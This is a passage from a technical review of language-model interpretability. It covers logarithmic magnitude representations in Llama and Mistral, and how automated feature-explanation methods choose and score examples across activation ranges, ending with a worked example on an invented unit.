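A logarithmic scale fitted better than an ordinary one for numbers, durations and physical distances, at all 16 later layers of a Llama model and a Mistral model. For numbers in Llama, the rank correlation between actual and predicted distances peaked at 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic scale and at 0.51 to 0.69 for the ordinary one.

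This is roughly what Ganguli and Simoncelli's theory predicts, because small numbers occur more often in text. In a collection of web pages similar to typical training data, the frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to n^(−0.77). Since the best achievable threshold is inversely proportional to frequency, it should be about 35 times larger at 1,000 than at 10, compared with 100 times larger under Weber's law.

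These distances don't account for how much activations vary between sentences, so they don't measure discriminability on their own. Cacioli's measure of local precision is 1 divided by the distance between neighbouring test numbers, so it decreases with distance, whereas discriminability increases. The test numbers were also unevenly spaced, with steps from 1 to 300. It is therefore unclear from this measure whether precision declines with magnitude.

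The models then had to choose the larger of two quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by 5% to 89% when it was three times as large. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio, although its activations followed the logarithmic scale as consistently as Llama's. Mistral also performed at chance when asked which of two ordinary numbers was larger. Cacioli later added a Qwen model, which followed the logarithmic scale less closely than the other two but compared quantities more accurately. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 79% for Llama and 75% for Mistral.

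For durations and distances, Llama and Mistral both performed at chance even though the separation was again logarithmic. But those questions mixed units, and the activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were not close together, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing quantities. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit in that case, but did not. The number test has a similar gap, because Cacioli measured separation for numerals but the questions often used words.

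So separation in the activations does not reliably predict behaviour, possibly because the model makes the comparison somewhere else. Cacioli trained a probe to find the direction in which activations changed with magnitude, then pushed Llama's activations along it. At layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was relatively weak, this changed the model's answers about four times as much as pushing in random directions, but only 1.2 times as much at layer 23, where the pattern was strongest.

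The result at layer 5 is evidence that an early representation of magnitude influences the comparison, though the probability of an answer changed by only 2.8 percentage points on average. The weak effect at layer 23 is harder to interpret. With 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, many directions would have fitted the data perfectly, and Cacioli tested only one. If the later representation is curved, as Haiku's character count is, pushing the activations along any straight direction would also soon move them off the curve. Moving the activations from one number's average to another's, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts, would be a fairer test of whether the model uses the later representation.

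## Which activation ranges should an interpretability study sample?

Researchers understood the line-breaking features in Claude 3.5 Haiku only after they varied the character count, but they can't run an experiment like that on each of a sparse autoencoder's millions of features. They therefore have a language model write most explanations, and the examples they give it determine which part of the activation range each explanation describes.

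### How automated systems choose examples

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain every neuron in GPT-2. They ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most, because this worked better than showing it random texts (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*).

Many systems still work this way. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) highlights the tokens that activate a feature most and asks a language model to describe the pattern. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses a looser variant as a baseline, drawing 15 texts at random from a feature's 1,000 strongest activations. If a feature is active 1,000 times in the dataset, the texts come from its whole range, but if it is active 100,000 times, they come from the top 1% of its activations.

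Other systems also sample weaker activations. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes 16 examples from above the median activation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) show the explainer 40 passages from different quantiles (equal-sized groups of activations sorted by strength). Quirke and colleagues do the same with deciles (ten groups) for their binary features.

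"Random" examples can be drawn from the whole dataset or only from texts that activate the unit. Most texts in the whole dataset don't activate it, which probably explains why examples drawn this way helped GPT-4 so little. Paulo and colleagues' random examples all activate the feature, so they show its typical behaviour.

### What simulation, detection and fuzzing measure

In simulation, a language model reads only the explanation and predicts the unit's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Correlation depends on squared differences, so strong activations count much more than weak ones. Suppose a unit is rarely active and its nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution. If the predictions were perfect for the stronger half of those activations and zero everywhere else, the correlation would still be 0.98. If they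 were perfect for only the strongest tenth, it would be 0.77.

The choice of test texts often further favours the highest activations. Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. If a unit is active on 1% of texts, a random sample of 25 has a 78% chance of containing no active text, so middling activations hardly affect the score. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, which it interprets as accounting for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked the explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

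A test that favours strong activations can also give a high score to an explanation that is too broad. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe a neuron that responds to pets. The label "animal" fits every strongly activating image, and only images of other animals, such as bears and flamingos, would expose the error. To test the scoring methods, they took correct labels and added one wrong positive for every right one. Correlation fell noticeably in 99.9% of cases when calculated over all inputs, but in only 60% when calculated over top and random inputs. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, also passed this test.

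In detection, which is simpler, a language model reads whole passages and uses the explanation to pick out the ones that should activate the unit. An explanation that fits only the top of the activation range gets a perfect score if all the active passages come from there. If half the passages are inactive and the active ones come equally from all ten deciles, an explanation that covers only the top three deciles gets at most 65% accuracy. But detection doesn't distinguish barely active passages from strongly active ones, so even a perfect score doesn't mean that the explanation predicts activation strength.

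Testing an explanation on equal numbers of active and inactive passages also hides how common false positives are. If the explanation fits every active passage and 5% of the inactive ones, its accuracy on this sample is 97.5%. But if the unit is active on one passage in 1,000 overall, about 98% of the passages that fit the explanation don't activate it.

In fuzzing, the language model judges whether the right tokens are marked in each passage. Like detection, fuzzing can't reveal errors at activation levels the test leaves out. An explanation can also score well on fuzzing if it identifies the right words but not their context. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature explained as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The explanation scored 0.90 for fuzzing but only 0.43 for detection, which is worse than guessing.

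Because the scores have different weaknesses, Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports two scores for its descriptions. The average score for detecting activity was 0.76, where 0.5 is chance, but the rank correlation between predicted and actual activation strength was only 0.46.

Oversampling strong activations is reasonable, because a small uniform sample may not contain a rare concept. The error is counting the oversampled inputs the same as the random ones. In Oikarinen and colleagues' version, 25 inputs come from the top 0.2% and 25 from the whole dataset. To represent the dataset, each random input should count about 500 times as much as each top one.

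*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) uses importance sampling. It mostly selects images that activate a neuron strongly and probably contain the concept in the neuron's proposed explanation. It then corrects for this uneven sampling by weighting each image in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. This requires about one thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

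### What comparisons of examples have found

Paulo and colleagues used more than 500 sparse features to compare three ways of choosing the 40 examples. They tested each explanation on 100 active passages, ten from each decile, and 100 inactive ones. The table gives the median scores. The embedding score uses a small text-embedding model to measure how similar each passage is to the explanation.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
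|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between features, and the embedding score reverses the order. The scores by decile show that explanations based on the strongest activations were better at rejecting inactive passages, but their accuracy fell more on weakly activating ones.

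Individual features can differ much more than the medians do. The explainer described one feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things when given only its strongest examples. Examples from the whole range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the broader explanation raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, sampling the whole range lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.54. The strongest examples were clearly about food and leftovers, but with examples from the whole range, the explainer missed this pattern and described prepositions and articles instead.

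Some comparisons favour explanations based on top examples because they test only on strong activations. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares explanations based on five of a neuron's 20 strongest examples with explanations based on five random examples from the whole dataset, but scores both only on inputs from the top 20. The explanations based on top examples scored higher, with 0.240 against 0.149 for neurons that respond to text and 0.160 against 0.140 for neurons that respond to images. The test leaves out weaker activations, so it can't show which explanations describe them better.

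Oikarinen and colleagues' crowd-sourced study did test the whole range, using 100 neurons from each of two vision models. Linear explanations limited to a single concept had an average correlation of 0.19 with the neurons' activations, compared with 0.12 to 0.16 for four other methods. The researchers think the linear explanations did better because only they were fitted to the whole range. These explanations may also have benefited from SigLIP, which helped to write them, choose the test images and interpret the human ratings. When the researchers interpreted the ratings without SigLIP, the linear explanations still scored highest, but in ResNet-50 their lead was little larger than the statistical uncertainty.

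Showing what a unit does not respond to can help more than adding more strong examples. Gu and colleagues asked a language model which of two similar photographs would activate a sparse vision feature more. On one set of bird photographs, it was right 66.3% of the time after seeing top-activating images. Adding images with low activations raised this to 73.0%, and then adding reconstructed images with the feature turned down and up raised it to 74.8%. Across eight combinations of dataset and vision model, the low-activation images added 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points, and the reconstructions then changed accuracy by −0.7 to +1.8 points. The two test photographs always differed greatly in activation, so these results don't show how well the examples explain intermediate activations.

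### Matching the range to the purpose

A researcher naming a yes-or-no concept needs both strong activations and near misses, which are inputs that resemble the strong examples but barely activate the unit. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, because it responds more narrowly to the programming language Dart. Web development texts about other programming languages would have been useful near misses.

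Random inactive texts are too easy as counterexamples because they rarely contain the words that would expose an error, as with the binary "search" feature. Paulo and colleagues suggest using texts that activate similar features instead. The robot study compared each feature's description with descriptions of other features. One scored 0.97, but the others scored 0.92 on the same clips because several features responded to similar movements.

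Explaining how a unit responds to an ordered property, such as temperature, requires the whole response curve, including inputs that hardly activate the unit. The researcher should take equal numbers of inputs at each value of the property rather than sample by activation quantile. A unit with a bell-shaped curve responds equally to inputs on opposite sides of its peak, so a medium quantile could mix cold days with hot ones.

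A study of an alarm that flags a concept whenever a unit's activation exceeds a threshold needs examples near that threshold. In the earlier example, the concept occurs in one token in 1,000, and activations average 4 with the concept and 0 without it, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what would happen in a million tokens.

| Alarm threshold | Instances caught, out of 1,000 | False alarms |
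|---|---|---|
| 3 | 841 | about 1,350 |
| 4 | 500 | 32 |
| 5 | 159 | fewer than 1 |

To choose between thresholds of 3 and 4, the researcher needs to know what fraction of the activations between them are genuine, which here is 21%. Labelling 200 tokens from that range would estimate this fraction with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A sample of 200 tokens from the whole text would probably include none from the range, and the strongest examples would not help because they exceed both thresholds.

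*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) faced a similar trade-off in using an activation threshold to select examples for explanations. Raising the threshold improved the interpretation scores but left fewer features with enough examples. The paper used a threshold of 15, but that number does not carry over to other models, whose activations have different scales.

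To account for a unit's total effect, a researcher has to multiply each activation range's frequency by its average effect on the output, as Top Impact does for the channels of ResNet-50.

### A measuring procedure, worked on an invented unit

Suppose a language model has a unit, and the texts that activate it most strongly all mention temperatures around 20°C, so researchers label it "mild weather".

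The researcher chooses temperature as the property to vary, writes 200 sentences with a gap for it, and fills each gap with values from −4°C to 44°C in steps of 4°C, producing 2,600 inputs. At each temperature, the researcher records the mean and spread of the activation just after the number across the 200 sentences. The standard error of each mean is at most about 0.1.

The slope at each temperature is the difference between the means on either side, divided by the number of degrees between them. At 28°C, for example, it is (8.8 − 3.2) / 8, or 0.70 per degree. The discrimination threshold is the spread divided by the slope. The table shows the warm half of the curve, and the cold half mirrors it.

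| Temperature | Mean activation | Spread | Slope per degree | Slope divided by spread | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 10.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 24°C | 8.8 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 2.9° |
| 28°C | 6.1 | 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.6° |
| 32°C | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.4° |
| 36°C | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 1.7° |
| 40°C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 3.1° |

The unit separates similar temperatures best near 32°C, where its activation is about a third of the maximum, and worst at the peak, where its strongest examples come from. But its discrimination threshold is at best about a tenth of the flank width, so if the temperature could be anything, the peak and the flanks would be about equally informative in this unit alone.

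Next, the researcher finds out which activations affect the model. The researcher runs the model on a million tokens of ordinary text, sorts the tokens by the unit's activation, and sets the activation to zero in one range at a time. To get each range's share of the total effect, the researcher multiplies the average rise in prediction error by the number of tokens in that range. In a separate test on the controlled sentences about warm days, the researcher lowers the activation by just 0.5 and measures the change in the probability that the next word is "hot".

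| Activation | Tokens per million | Rise in error per token, set to zero | Share of total effect | Change in probability of "hot", lowered by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 6,000 | 0.01 | 21% | 1.0 point |
| 2 to 5 | 2,500 | 0.04 | 34% | 1.5 points |
| 5 to 8 | 900 | 0.10 | 31% | 0.8 points |
| Above 8 | 200 | 0.20 | 14% | 0.1 points |

Activations above 8 have the largest individual effects when removed, but the two middle ranges account for about two thirds of the total effect. Small changes in activation matter most between 2 and 5, the range that contains the most informative point on the curve. "Mild weather" is a fair name for the peak, but a researcher who wants to know how the model distinguishes warm days from hot ones should study activations between 2 and 5.

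Researchers should also check that each intervention did what they intended. When Gu and colleagues changed individual features of image patches, reconstructed the image and ran it through the vision model again, the changed feature had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. For the temperature unit, the researcher should also make an equally large change in a random direction, since any disturbance might affect the output.

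The controlled sentences vary only temperature, so they can't reveal an unrelated second role. To find one, the researcher has to read ordinary texts from each activation range. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a suitable check for vision neurons, which compares random inputs that fit the explanation with random inputs that activate the neuron within a chosen range but don't fit. If many of the temperature unit's activations between 2 and 5 came from football scores, the curve would still be correct but the explanation would be incomplete.

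### Why start at the top, and what it costs to go further

Top examples are a good place to start. A program only has to keep a short list for each unit as it reads the dataset, and the researcher doesn't need to know in advance which property matters. For example, it was the texts about mild weather that suggested varying the temperature. Strong activations are also often more specific than weak ones, and Oikarinen and colleagues suggest they may be enough to describe many sparse features.

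A study that samples only the highest activations can label the unit correctly but miss how far its response extends, which small differences it distinguishes, and any second role it has at lower activations. It also provides no evidence about where to set an alarm threshold or about most of the unit's total effect.

Sampling from a wider range of activations adds almost nothing to the cost, because the explainer still reads 40 passages. Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million features costs about $200. The main risk is a vague explanation, as with the food feature, but a researcher can write one explanation from the top activations and another from the whole range, then test both.

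Testing is more expensive. For 100,000 features with 100 passages each, Paulo and colleagues estimate $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing, and $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation with the same language model. Human ratings cost far more. In Oikarinen and colleagues' study, having three people label every image would have cost about $600 per explanation. With importance sampling and a better way of combining ratings, two people labelled 90 images for 72 cents, with an expected error of 12% to 16% in the correlation.

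Controlled experiments mainly require the researcher's time, because someone has to choose a property and write suitable inputs. Most units aren't worth that effort. Detection scores for each decile can help identify the ones that are. If an explanation works in the top deciles but fails in the middle ones, the unit may have a second role or respond to an ordered property missing from its label.
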